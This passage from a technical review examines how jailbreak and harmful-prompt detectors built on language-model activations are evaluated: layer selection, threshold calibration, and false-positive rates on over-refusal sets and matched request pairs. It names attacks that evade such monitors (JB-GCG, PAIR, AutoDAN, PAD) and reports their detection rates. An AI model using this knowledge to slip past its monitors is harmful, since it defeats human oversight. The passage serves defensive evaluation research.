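These figures are close to a worst case. Each layer of a language model makes a fairly small change to the vectors it receives, so probes on neighbouring layers tend to rank prompts in the same order and make similar errors. If the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With 100 prompts of each kind, the best of 32 layers then has an average AUROC of 0.560 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.527 for ρ = 0.9. The excess is also smaller for good probes, because their measured AUROC varies less. At a true AUROC of 0.94, the standard deviation is about 0.018 instead of 0.041.

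Distribution shift also contributes to the gain from choosing a layer with test labels. Suppose layer 12 is best on the validation prompts, layer 20 is best on the benchmark, and the difference is real. Reporting layer 20 credits the detector with an adaptation that nobody could have made in advance, and more test prompts would only confirm that layer 20 is better on the benchmark. The same applies to anything else an evaluator chooses by its test result, including random seeds. Choosing seeds this way favoured the detector MTK in the tests on real-user traffic.

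### Nested cross-validation

If an evaluator runs ordinary cross-validation at every layer and reports the highest average, they have used the held-out prompts to choose the layer. Nested cross-validation keeps those prompts out of that choice too. With five folds at each level, it works as follows.

1. Set aside one fifth of the prompts.
2. On the other four fifths, run an ordinary five-fold cross-validation at every layer and pick the best layer.
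3. Train a probe at that layer on all four fifths, then score the prompts set aside in step 1.
4. Repeat until each fifth has been set aside once, and average the five results.

If the detector needs a threshold, the evaluator sets it in step 2 from the scores of prompts held out in the inner folds. The chosen layer may differ across the five rounds, which is fine because the average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including its choice of layer. For a 36-layer model, the procedure takes 905 fits of a small classifier instead of 180, but the extra computation is modest because the language model still processes each prompt only once.

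Prompts that share an origin must stay in the same fold at both levels of nested cross-validation, or the evaluator will select the layer best at recognising near-copies. Nested cross-validation also corrects only for noise. All the folds come from one collection of prompts, so measuring performance on a different source requires a separate benchmark scored with everything frozen. When labelled prompts are plentiful, a single validation set for choosing the layer serves the same purpose more simply, as in Schwarz's study.

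### Detection rates "at 1% FPR"

A detection rate read off the test set's own ROC curve comes from a budget oracle, as explained in the first section. The calibration theory in the second section shows how imprecise the label "1% FPR" can be.

With 100 harmless test prompts, a 1% false-positive limit allows one false alarm, so the evaluator can lower the threshold to just above the second-highest harmless score. For a threshold at that score, the Beta formula gives an average true false-positive rate of 2/101, or about 2%. The average is 1.5% with 200 harmless prompts and 1.1% with 1,000. The stated 1% understates the true rate because the threshold is set as low as these particular test prompts allow.

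The scatter between test sets matters more than this bias. In the worked example, attacks have a mean score of 3.5 and ordinary prompts a mean of 0. At a true false-positive rate of 1%, the probe catches 88% of attacks. With the threshold at the second-highest of the scores from 100 ordinary prompts, it catches 90% on average, but the rate ranges from 75% to 97% across 95% of test sets. A difference of ten percentage points between two detectors tested on different sets of this size could be chance.

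More harmless prompts would fix both problems, but the ROC curve still wouldn't show how many false alarms a frozen threshold would produce on the benchmark. To measure that, an evaluator can freeze a threshold meant to give a 1% false-positive rate, then report the detection rate and the actual false-positive rate on the benchmark.

### What published studies selected, and on which data

Four recent studies show how researchers choose the layer or threshold in practice. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* introduced the PRISM probe. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether jailbreaks leave a trace in a model's uncertainty from one token to the next. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) broke an existing activation-based detector and proposed another, RTV. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* reads a model's output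 probabilities instead of its hidden activations, but the same questions apply to its thresholds.

| Study | How it chose the layer | How it set the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* | Best cross-validated accuracy, on the prompts that also give the reported result | Fixed at 0.5 |
| Nikolenko and colleagues | Depth with the best average result over three models | None; reports AUROC only |
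| Derya and Sunar | Three layers, chosen from an experiment on refusal and from the behaviour of the attack | 95th percentile of 200 separate calibration scores; in one appendix, the test prompts |
| *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* | No layer | The 450 harmless prompts of the evaluation |

#### Layers

PRISM's main test uses 600 household instructions for robots, half of them safe. For Qwen 2.5 3B, a five-fold sweep over 36 layers picked layer 27, and the reported accuracy of 86.2% comes from the same sweep. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* acknowledges that this is not a fully nested protocol. The standard error of an accuracy of 86% on 600 prompts is 1.4 points, so if all 36 layers were equally good and independent, the best would look about 3 points better than it is. This is a rough ceiling on how much choosing the layer this way inflates the reported accuracy.

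A difference of three points is too small to explain PRISM's lead over a classifier that only counts words, which reached 79.8%. PRISM's lead is less secure over two more flexible classifiers that read the same activations, a support vector machine (82.8%) and a small neural network (83.0%). The sweep picked the layer that suited PRISM's linear probe, and neither competitor had its own sweep. The study concludes that nothing more complex than a linear probe is needed. That may be right, but the comparison is biased towards that conclusion.

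A second experiment shows how related prompts affect layer selection. Its 10,000 sentences about putting household objects in various places come from only 650 pairs of object and place, so each pair appears in about 15 wordings. With random folds, nearly every test sentence has other wordings of the same pair in the training data. PRISM did best at layer 25, with an AUROC of 0.905. As a control, the researchers reassigned the safe and unsafe labels among the pairs without regard to physics, and a probe trained on those labels still reached 0.735 by memorising pairs. When they kept all wordings of a pair in the same fold, PRISM fell to 0.718 and the control to 0.398.

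They didn't choose the layer again for this stricter test, and they say that 0.718 is therefore not a fully nested estimate. The remaining bias could go either way, and only a nested run would show which. The labels of the held-out pairs helped to choose layer 25, which favours the probe. But the sweep selected for layers that are good at recognising familiar pairs, and another layer might do better on new ones.

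Nikolenko and colleagues score prompts without training a classifier. They take each token's vector at a chosen layer and multiply it by the matrix that the model normally applies only after its last layer, which gives a provisional probability distribution for the next token. They then compute the entropy of each distribution, a measure of the model's uncertainty, and check whether it tends to rise or fall along the prompt. Their simplest score, monotonicity, is the share of token-to-token steps where entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts.

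They computed their scores at eight depths in each model and report those from about 69% of the way through, because that depth gave the best average over Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They call this analysis exploratory. At that depth, monotonicity has a mean AUROC of 0.941 on Llama and Qwen and 0.759 on Gemma, over six pairings of harmful and harmless prompt sets.

The paper's appendix gives the results at the other depths, which show how much the choice matters. Averaged over the three models, monotonicity scores 0.880 at the reported depth and about 0.865 at the depths on either side. On Llama, every depth from 12% to 81% gives between 0.926 and 0.947. Using one depth for all three models also limits how much selection can raise the scores. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between entropy and position in the prompt, scores 0.798, 0.752 and 0.796 at the common depth. Choosing the best depth for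 each model would have given 0.842, 0.819 and 0.832.

For Derya and Sunar's RTV, the layers matter less than the attack prompts used in designing it. RTV measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction, the difference between the mean activations of harmful and harmless prompts. It takes this measurement at layers 18, 25 and 32 and at the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It then computes how far these lie from two groups of calibration prompts, one harmless and one of plainly worded harmful requests, adjusting for the spread within each group. A prompt far from both raises an alarm. (A false positive here can thus be a plain harmful request that RTV mistakes for a jailbreak.)

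On JB-GCG, an attack that Derya and Sunar built to defeat the older detector, the three layers together have an AUROC of 0.9946. Layers 18 and 32 alone do slightly better, at 0.9964, so Derya and Sunar did not simply choose the combination with the highest AUROC. RTV uses no jailbreaks for calibration, as the paper states, but the idea for it came from looking at JB-GCG prompts, whose alignment with the refusal direction is near zero at layer 18 and moves towards that of harmful requests by layer 32.

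At its 5% operating point, RTV detects all 164 JB-GCG prompts. On nine standard attacks, with 50 prompts each and no recalibration, it detects between 58% and 100%. Its detection rate is low on PAIR (58%), in which a second language model rewrites the request until it works, and on AutoDAN (72%). These nine attacks did not inspire RTV's design, so its results on them are a better guide than the JB-GCG result to how it would perform on a new attack.

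The older detector, JBShield, has a different advantage. It selects one of its layers separately for each attack method, using about 30 examples of that method. Derya and Sunar point out that this assumes the defender knows which method an incoming prompt uses. Even if JBShield selects the layer using only calibration data, it still depends on information that an operator would not have.

#### Score direction

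In the experiment with objects and places, several methods had AUROCs far below 0.5 once each pair stayed in one fold, including the word-counting classifier at 0.254. This happens because the data are balanced. Suppose an object appears in two safe and two unsafe pairs. Holding out an unsafe pair leaves two safe pairs and one unsafe pair in the training data, so a classifier that uses only the object learns that the object is mostly safe and misclassifies the held-out pair.

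Flipping the sign would raise word counting's score from 0.254 to 0.746, above PRISM's 0.718. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* keeps the direction fixed and does not count such reversals as performance. Instead, it compares PRISM with the relabelled control, which has the same distortion.

Direction matters even more for Nikolenko and colleagues because it differs between models. In harmful prompts, entropy falls along the prompt in Llama and Qwen but rises in Gemma. They estimated one direction per model on held-out data and kept it for all their main results, which is the right procedure. They may have been less strict in their appendix, which lists 24 features at eight depths. None of the 384 values for Llama and Gemma is below 0.5, which is hard to explain if they used one direction per model for every feature. This suggests that they gave many features whichever direction produced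 the higher value. The main results are not affected.

Because the direction was fixed, a failure on another set of harmless prompts is visible. The six main pairings use harmless prompts from UltraChat, which are mostly routine requests, and from WildJailbreak. Nikolenko and colleagues then replaced these with the harmless prompts of JailbreakBench, which cover subjects close to those of harmful prompts, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The mean AUROC of monotonicity fell from 0.941 to 0.348 on Llama, from 0.941 to 0.347 on Qwen and from 0.759 to 0.436 on Gemma. On Llama and Qwen, a harmless JailbreakBench prompt ranks above a harmful request about 65% of the time.

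With roughly 100 prompts of each kind, 0.348 is more than three standard deviations below chance, so it reflects a shift rather than noise. An evaluator who refitted the direction on JailbreakBench would have reported about 0.65 for Llama and described the signal as weak but present. Nikolenko and colleagues interpret the result to mean that the score responds to how a prompt is built, not to whether it is harmful. They don't expect many more false alarms on routine requests. They have not yet compared their scores with simple baselines such as prompt length, so it is unclear what the 0.941 measures.

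#### Thresholds

PRISM provides a small comparison between a default threshold and an oracle. At the default of 0.5, it flags 41 of the 300 safe household tasks and catches 258 of the 300 unsafe ones, for an F1 of 0.861. An appendix reports its decisions at 0.35, the threshold with the best F1 on the same tasks. There it flags 47 safe tasks and catches 267 unsafe ones, for an F1 of 0.870. The gain of less than 0.01 is about what theory predicts when training and test prompts come from the same collection, because there is no shift to adapt to. A later section covers direct measurements across different prompt sources, which exist mainly for detectors that read text.

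The appendix also uses a threshold of about 0.029, but only to compare PRISM with a language model asked to judge the same tasks. This threshold raises PRISM's false-positive rate to the language model's 27.3%, and at that rate a statistical test showed no difference in accuracy between the two. Using an oracle threshold is harmless here because nobody proposes to run PRISM at 0.029.

Derya and Sunar use both frozen and oracle thresholds. RTV's main threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores of 100 harmless and 100 harmful calibration prompts, which are separate from the test prompts but drawn from the same datasets. This threshold is frozen by the definitions used here. In an appendix, they test how few calibration prompts RTV needs, and for each calibration size they reset the threshold to give 5% false positives on the test prompts.

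| Calibration prompts of each kind | Threshold | JB-GCG prompts detected | False positives, 100 harmless | False positives, 100 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.03 | 79.3% | 2 | 8 |
| 20 | 5.19 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 30 | 4.80 | 97.0% | 4 | 6 |
| 50 | 4.49 | 100% | 7 | 3 |
| 100 | 4.71 | 100% | 7 | 3 |

The last two columns add up to 10 in every row, which is 5% of 200. Derya and Sunar remark that the false-positive rate stays close to its target, but resetting the threshold guarantees this. The appendix shows that 20 prompts of each kind are enough to locate the two groups and measure their spread, but not that 40 prompts are enough to set a threshold. Certifying a 5% false-positive budget takes at least 59 prompts.

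The frozen threshold may also be too low, because it was set on the same calibration prompts that determined the refusal direction and the centre and spread of each group. Those prompts lie closer to their group than new prompts do. In the textbook case of 100 normally distributed prompts with 15 numbers each, the squared distance from the centre is on average about 22% larger for new prompts than for the prompts used in the fit. RTV uses a more stable estimate of the spread, which reduces the effect by an unknown amount. Any remaining effect would lower the frozen threshold and raise the realised false-positive rate above 5%. The paper doesn't report the realised rate at that threshold. RTV probably still detects JB-GCG there, since a lower threshold catches at least as many attacks.

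The paper also reports that RTV detects 133 of the 164 JB-GCG prompts, or 81%, at 1% FPR, but it doesn't describe how it set that threshold. Whether the 1% refers to the 200 calibration prompts or the 200 legitimate test prompts, the threshold depends on the two or three highest scores in that set.

*Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* sets budget-oracle thresholds, described in the first section, on 200 general instructions from AlpacaEval and the safe prompts of XSTest. Diffusion language models fill in a masked response over many steps. The detector compares the probabilities of refusal words and compliance words before the first step, then tracks two signs that the response is changing unusually fast. At a combined budget of 5%, it flags 23 of the 450 prompts, or 5.1%, and the small excess looks like rounding. Because the thresholds were chosen to meet that budget on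 the same prompts, only the detection rates are measurements, and they vary widely. On LLaDA-8B, the detector catches 75% of plain harmful requests but 14% of PAD attacks, which plant connecting phrases throughout the response.

The signal that responds to PAD on LLaDA-8B has an AUROC of 0.90 but catches only 24% of the attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. The paper explains that the average scores of attacks and harmless prompts are well apart, but the extremes overlap. It reports both the AUROC and the detection rate; a reader given only the AUROC might have thought the detector was ready for use.

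A later comparison of four ways to combine the signals sets thresholds on "held-out" harmless predictions. For three of the four, the measured false-positive rate is 10.0%, which matches the 10% limit. This suggests that the predictions were held out only from training the combination, and that the study set the thresholds on the same prompts it used to measure the false-positive rate.

The study also includes one real transfer test, which set each signal's threshold to give 5% false alarms on AlpacaEval alone and then applied it to XSTest. The false-alarm rate on XSTest was between 0% and 4.0%. XSTest's over-refusal prompts therefore cause fewer false alarms for this detector than ordinary instructions do, so including them in the calibration set lowers the thresholds and helps detection. On LLaDA-8B, for example, at the AlpacaEval threshold, the signal that responds to PAD gives 10 false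 alarms on AlpacaEval and none on XSTest. A 5% false-alarm rate on the combined 450 prompts allows 22, and if nearly all of them fell on AlpacaEval, the rate on ordinary instructions would be close to 11%. The paper doesn't report detection rates at the AlpacaEval thresholds, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

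## Controlled transfer tests on over-refusal prompts and matched harmless requests

The detector for diffusion language models flagged at most 4% of XSTest's safe prompts with thresholds set on ordinary instructions. In *The Entanglement Wall*, published in July 2026, Schwarz found even lower rates for five activation-based probes. At the same thresholds, those probes flagged between 69% and 99% of legitimate requests about dangerous subjects.

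### Five probes and 450 matched pairs

Schwarz built one probe for each of five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Mistral Small 24B, and the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen 2.5. He used only AdvBench and Alpaca to fit the probes, select their layers and set thresholds meant to catch 95% of harmful requests, and he changed none of these afterward.

Each pair in the test data contains a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same subject. Schwarz withholds the texts because some are dangerous, but his running example contrasts adapting a malicious program for unauthorised deployment with analysing it during an authorised incident response. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand, keeping those that shared a concrete topic and a similar form. He labelled a request harmful if fulfilling it would materially help someone cause harm, so dangerous vocabulary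 alone was not enough for that label.

The 450 pairs form four groups of 70, 120, 217 and 43. The group of 70 is the main test because Schwarz generated it separately and first reviewed it without knowing which request in each pair was meant to be harmful.

| Model | AUROC, AdvBench against XSTest | XSTest prompts flagged (of 250) | AUROC on the 70 pairs | Harmful requests flagged (of 70) | Legitimate requests flagged (of 70) |
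|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0 | 0.701 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 3 | 0.751 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0 | 0.812 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 1 | 0.818 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0 | 0.860 | 66 | 48 |

The probes still caught 94% to 98% of 320 new AdvBench requests and 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs. But they also produced many false positives, which the threshold rule does not limit. On the other 380 pairs, they flagged 47% to 100% of the legitimate requests and 84% to 100% of the harmful ones, depending on the model and the group.

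The scores carry some information about which request is harmful. In 83% to 93% of the 70 pairs, the harmful request scores above its legitimate partner. AUROC is lower because it compares each harmful request with all 70 legitimate ones. On Llama, for example, the harmful request scores higher in 58 pairs, but the AUROC is only 0.70 because a legitimate request about one subject often scores above a harmful request about another. An operator receives prompts without partners and needs one threshold for all subjects, so the order within pairs is little help.

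### Why a good XSTest result did not predict this

For all five models, the middle 80% of scores for legitimate requests lies entirely above the middle 80% of XSTest scores. The frozen threshold is above nearly all XSTest scores and below most scores for legitimate requests.

The most likely explanation is a difference in subject matter. Many XSTest prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", contain an alarming word but have a harmless subject. The legitimate requests in the pairs have a dangerous subject and a harmless purpose. A probe that responds to dangerous subjects will therefore do well on many XSTest prompts and badly on the pairs.

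XSTest may also be easy for any detector trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. Schwarz trained two text classifiers on the same prompts, one using words and word pairs and the other using short sequences of characters, and set their thresholds by the same rule. The classifiers flagged 4.8% and 0.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, but 66% and 80% of the legitimate requests in the 70 pairs, where their AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.567 were barely above chance. So a detector can have a low false-positive rate on XSTest without representing what a prompt asks for. Sentence form alone may keep the rate low, since most AdvBench requests are commands and XSTest's prompts are short questions.

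Length is another possible cause. The requests in the 70 pairs have 20 to 38 words, far more than most XSTest questions. Schwarz's probes take the largest value of each coordinate over all the tokens, so longer requests have more chances of producing a large value, which could shift the scores regardless of content. The study doesn't separate the effect of length from that of subject matter.

The XSTest figures also provide less evidence than they appear to. The high AUROCs (0.996 to 0.999) and the low false-positive rates are largely the same finding, because both use the same 250 XSTest prompts as harmless examples.

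Some detectors produce many false positives on XSTest. Schwarz also tested a score computed from activations while the model writes the start of its reply, with the threshold fixed at zero. It flagged 63% to 70% of XSTest's safe prompts on three models, and 46% to 74% of the legitimate requests in the 70 pairs. On Llama and Mistral, the rate was higher on XSTest. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe with a threshold meant to flag 1% of a general instruction corpus flagged 15% of an over-refusal set and 26% of the harmless prompts in the study's main benchmark. A detector's false-positive rate can therefore be higher on other harmless prompts than on an over-refusal set.

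### Whether the threshold or the score is at fault

If a detector flags 69 of 70 legitimate requests, its threshold may simply be too low. Raising it would solve the problem if the harmful requests scored higher still. Schwarz tests this with what he calls cross-validated balanced threshold error, which keeps the score fixed and resets only the threshold. In a five-fold cross-validation that keeps pairs together, he picks the threshold that minimises the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate on four folds, then counts its errors on the fifth. The counts from all five held-out folds give

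error = ½ (misses / harmful requests + false positives / harmless requests).

A detector that flags everything or nothing has an error of 0.5. Because this is held-out recalibration, the improvement over the frozen threshold estimates how much of the error an operator could remove by resetting the threshold. The remaining error comes mainly from the score, plus some noise from setting a threshold on only 56 pairs.

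The table gives this error for the 70 pairs. The errors at the frozen thresholds are calculated from Schwarz's counts.

| Score | Models | Legitimate requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | Error, frozen threshold | Error, refitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (the main probes) | 5 | 69–99% | 94–100% | 0.37–0.50 | 0.23–0.33 |
| Logistic regression | 5 | 1–7% | 43–67% | 0.20–0.30 | 0.16–0.30 |
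| Support vector machine | 5 | 1–21% | 20–57% | 0.32–0.41 | 0.23–0.38 |
| Small neural network | 5 | 0–6% | 29–53% | 0.26–0.36 | 0.18–0.36 |
| Whitened mean difference | 3 | 16–26% | 94–97% | 0.11–0.14 | 0.07–0.09 |
| Local covariance | 3 | 13–16% | 87–94% | 0.09–0.14 | 0.11–0.14 |
| Score from the start of the reply | 3 | 46–74% | 90–99% | 0.25–0.39 | 0.09–0.23 |

For the main probes, both the threshold and the score contribute to the error. Refitting the threshold lowers the error by 14 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. The remaining error is 0.229 to 0.329, or 32 to 46 wrong decisions on 140 requests, and for every model it is larger than the reduction from refitting. Before the test, Schwarz set criteria for calling a result an "entanglement wall", including a refitted error whose 95% interval lies entirely above 0.20. Llama and the two Mistral models met all the criteria,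 but the two Qwen models did not, because their intervals start at 0.171.

#### Other classifiers on the same activations

Logistic regression, the support vector machine and the small neural network use the same activation vectors, layers, training prompts and threshold rule as the main probes. They catch 92% to 97% of the 320 new AdvBench requests, so the rule works on prompts like those used to set the threshold. On the pairs, however, they make the opposite mistake and miss many harmful requests, catching only 20% to 67% of them while flagging 0% to 21% of the legitimate ones.

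None of these 15 probes flagged any XSTest prompt. An evaluator with only the AdvBench and XSTest results would have rated them about as highly as the main probes. The evaluator could not have told from those results that one way of fitting the weights would produce a detector that flags nearly everything on a dangerous subject, and another would produce one that misses half of the attacks.

Refitting the threshold substantially reduces the error of some of these probes. For logistic regression on Qwen 2.5 32B, the error falls from 0.30 to 0.16. On Llama it rises slightly, from 0.27 to 0.30, which shows how noisy a threshold set on so few pairs can be.

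#### Scores that use covariance

The two covariance-based scores use a larger and more varied reference set than the main probes, with 3,008 requests in 43 categories rather than 200 requests. Both scores average the activations over the user's tokens and compress the result to at most 150 numbers. The whitened mean difference compares a prompt with the average harmful and the average harmless request, taking into account how these numbers vary together. The local version estimates that variation separately for each prompt, using the 125 most similar harmful requests and the 125 most similar harmless ones.

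Schwarz set the detectors' thresholds at the fifth percentile of scores on 595 other harmful reference requests. At those thresholds, each of the six detectors (two scores on three models) flagged one of 479 harmless reference requests (0.2%). On the 70 pairs of legitimate and harmful requests, they flagged 13% to 26% of the legitimate requests and 87% to 97% of the harmful ones. Refitting the thresholds would reduce the error by at most about five percentage points.

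A better score thus removes most of the failure, even when the threshold isn't set on the pairs. The threshold is still unreliable, though, since a false-positive rate of 0.2% on the reference requests rose to at least 13% on the pairs. On the other three groups, the same thresholds flagged 5% to 14% of legitimate requests, but detection ranged from 56% to 91%. Schwarz chose these two scores because he had already seen that they ranked the pairs well, which makes their results somewhat optimistic. The scores differ from the main probes in reference data, prompt formatting and pooling, so it isn't clear which change helped.

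The score from the start of the reply is the clearest case of a bad threshold. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a threshold of zero flags 52 of the 70 legitimate requests, and the error is 0.39. Refitting the threshold lowers the error to 0.09.

#### Training on matched examples

Schwarz also trained classifiers on some of the 70 pairs and tested them on others. On three models, their AUROC was between 0.980 and 0.995, and their error at a refitted threshold was between 0.04 and 0.11. The activations therefore contain information that separates the two kinds of request, even though a direction learned from AdvBench and Alpaca misses much of it. But a classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of 0.955 when trained on the pairs. Wording alone largely separates the two kinds of request, so this part of the study is not evidence that activations are better than text.

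Matched examples have a similar effect on detectors of prompt injection. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, expanded their probes' training data with harmless text formatted like an injection and conversations with the injection removed. At an unchanged default threshold, this reduced the share of harmless look-alikes that the probes flagged from 92–98% to 3–16% across six models. A higher threshold could also have reduced these false alarms, but it would normally have missed more attacks. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% before retraining. The low false-alarm rates were measured on applications that were also in the training data.

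#### Matching false alarms

Giving every detector the same number of false alarms also isolates the score from the choice of threshold. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, argue that comparing detectors at their own thresholds mixes ranking with calibration, because any detector catches more harmful prompts if it flags more prompts overall. They set each threshold so that the detector flags exactly as many harmless test prompts as the language model itself refuses. This budget oracle is used to compare scores, not to predict performance in deployment.

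The test prompts are harmful and harmless requests reworded with persuasion, jailbreak-style wrappers and other changes. Even with a threshold fitted to these prompts, detectors that read the activations just before the reply begins caught only 44% of the harmful ones at the false-alarm rate tested, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals. Part of the detectors' advantage came from refusals that the string-matching test failed to recognise.

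### Limits of the matched pairs

The pairs are synthetic and don't show how often real users ask about dangerous subjects. An operator with few users who ask about them might see few false alarms from the same probes. Tests on ordinary user traffic measure a different false-alarm rate. Schwarz did not use any detector's scores to select the pairs, which rules out one way of making the test artificially hard. But a compressed version of Qwen 2.5 32B, one of the five models tested, wrote the requests in the main group.

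Schwarz was the only person who reviewed the pairs. A language model that labelled each request separately agreed with him on 94% of them. Dropping the disputed pairs changed each false-positive rate by at most four percentage points. The same model judged the two requests in a pair to have the same form in only 72% of its comparisons, so differences in form may explain some of the results.

The main group is also small. On Qwen 2.5 32B, 48 of its 70 legitimate requests were flagged, a rate of 69% with a 95% interval of 56% to 79%. Each of the group's ten categories has only seven legitimate requests, too few to tell which subjects are wrongly flagged most often.

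The Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B models are community versions whose publishers modified them to weaken refusals. This modification can't fully explain why the probes flagged legitimate requests, because the probes for the unmodified Mistral models flagged 97% and 99% of them.

Some requests in these pairs are legitimate because their text says the work is authorised, but an attacker can write the same words. A detector that makes no errors on the pairs might therefore be easy to deceive. Schwarz suggests basing policy decisions on authenticated evidence of authorisation, which no score computed from the prompt can provide.

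### Final-token probes at a threshold of 0.5

Not all probes have low false-positive rates on XSTest at a frozen threshold. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested probes that read only the activation vector of the prompt's last token. The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a system that uses such a probe to decide whether to activate a separate refusal mechanism. They were trained on plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts, and the threshold stayed at the default of 0.5.

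Doda tested harmful requests from the benchmark SORRY-Bench, first as written and then inside jailbreak templates from another benchmark, HarmBench. The last two columns of the table give results for a second detector, which uses all the tokens of the user's message.

| Model | Plain requests flagged | Requests in jailbreak templates flagged | XSTest prompts flagged | Jailbreaks flagged, all-token detector | XSTest prompts flagged, all-token detector |
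|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

(Rates of 32.5% and 9.5% are impossible with 250 prompts, so Doda apparently used only some of XSTest's safe prompts. All the figures fit a sample of 200.)

The final-token probes also caught over 99% of AdvBench requests and at least 96% of HarmBench's plain requests, so their weakness is specific to the templates. Doda could locate the original request inside the template in 279 of the missed jailbreaks. In all 279, the same probe scored above 0.5 somewhere in that request, but the score had fallen below the threshold by the last token.

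Using the highest score over all tokens, instead of the last token's score, flagged every jailbreak and every XSTest prompt at a threshold of 0.5. Doda concludes that simple pooling is unusable, but the comparison is a little unfair, because the highest score is usually larger than the last one and needs its own threshold. A new threshold might not help much, though, because the highest score for an XSTest prompt on Llama averages 0.998 out of a maximum of 1.

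The all-token detector compresses each token's vector to 64 numbers and fits two statistical models of how these change along a prompt, one for harmful training prompts and one for harmless ones. Its score for a prompt of T tokens is

s = (1/T) [log p(tokens | harmful) − log p(tokens | harmless)].

Doda set its threshold to maximize accuracy on the training prompts, without using jailbreaks or XSTest. On all three models, it missed fewer jailbreaks than the final-token probe and raised fewer false alarms on XSTest. Moving the final-token probe's threshold could not have lowered both error rates, so at least part of the problem was its score.

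This test also doesn't control for prompt length. The jailbreak templates add a lot of text, while XSTest's prompts are short, and the study includes no long harmless prompts. The score correlates only weakly to moderately with length within each set, but length could still affect the difference in scores between the sets. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic and leaves length-controlled tests to future work.

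### Harmless prompts with dangerous words

The highest false-positive rates on XSTest for probes that read the prompt come from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Wang and colleagues trained support vector machines on the last token's activations in the last layer, using various pairs of malicious and harmless prompt sets. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sets, but wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which were chosen for their dangerous words. They give only this range and don't say which training sets produced it.

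In a second experiment, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous terms in malicious prompts but kept their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Across three models and four malicious sets, the classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts without changing their meaning, the false-positive rate fell to between 0% and 17%. The classifiers had evidently learned how malicious prompts are phrased as well as which words they contain. GPT-4o had instructions to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, which must have produced some odd sentences, but this can't easily explain why rephrasing the same content removed most of the false positives.

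The classifiers also missed attacks from unfamiliar sets. After training on Alpaca and one of two malicious sets, they caught between 0.4% and 43% of AdvBench requests, depending on the model and the training set. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. Their wording experiments support this better than the AdvBench result does, because that result only measures accuracy at the classifier's default threshold. If all the scores shifted downwards, a classifier could catch almost nothing at that threshold and still rank harmful requests above harmless ones. Without an AUROC or a refitted threshold, the result doesn't show whether the score or the threshold failed.

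These frozen-threshold results on XSTest range from 0% to 80%, even though none of the detectors used its prompts for training or calibration:

| Detector | Training or reference data | Threshold | False positives on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz, main probes | AdvBench and Alpaca | Fifth percentile of harmful scores | 0–1.2% |
| Schwarz, three other classifiers | AdvBench and Alpaca | Fifth percentile of harmful scores | 0% |
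| Schwarz, text classifiers | AdvBench and Alpaca | Fifth percentile of harmful scores | 0.8% and 4.8% |
| Schwarz, start of the reply | Reference requests in 43 categories | Zero | 63–70% |
| Doda, final token | SafeSwitch training prompts | 0.5 | 23–36% |
| Doda, all tokens | SafeSwitch training prompts | Highest training accuracy | 6–15% |
| Wang and colleagues | Malicious and harmless sets, not specified for this test | Classifier's default | 40–80% |

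The models, training data, token positions and thresholds all differ, so we can't tell from the table which of them matters most. The table does show that a false-positive rate on XSTest applies to one detector at one threshold and is weak evidence about probes in general.

Probes trained on XSTest can still flag many harmless prompts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest's safe prompts and on unsafe prompts containing the same alarming words. On XSTest types held out from training, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a text-only classifier. On a separate set built from OR-Bench and Alpaca, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the 1,319 harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. Some of those prompts are probably mislabelled, but if only a few per cent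 of the labels were wrong, that would explain only a small part of the flags.

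## Tests on real-user traffic and twelve attack families

Over-refusal prompts and matched pairs are deliberately difficult, unlike most of what people type into a chatbot. Tehabsim and colleagues tested thresholds on prompts that people had sent to public chatbots. They set each threshold on curated instructions and froze it, then reset it on held-out user prompts. Most of the frozen thresholds produced at least twice as many false alarms as intended. The reset thresholds came close to the intended false-alarm rate but missed far more attacks.

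### Five detectors and twelve kinds of attack

The study tests five detectors on each of four open chat models from 2023 and 2024: Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Only four of the detectors use the model's internals.

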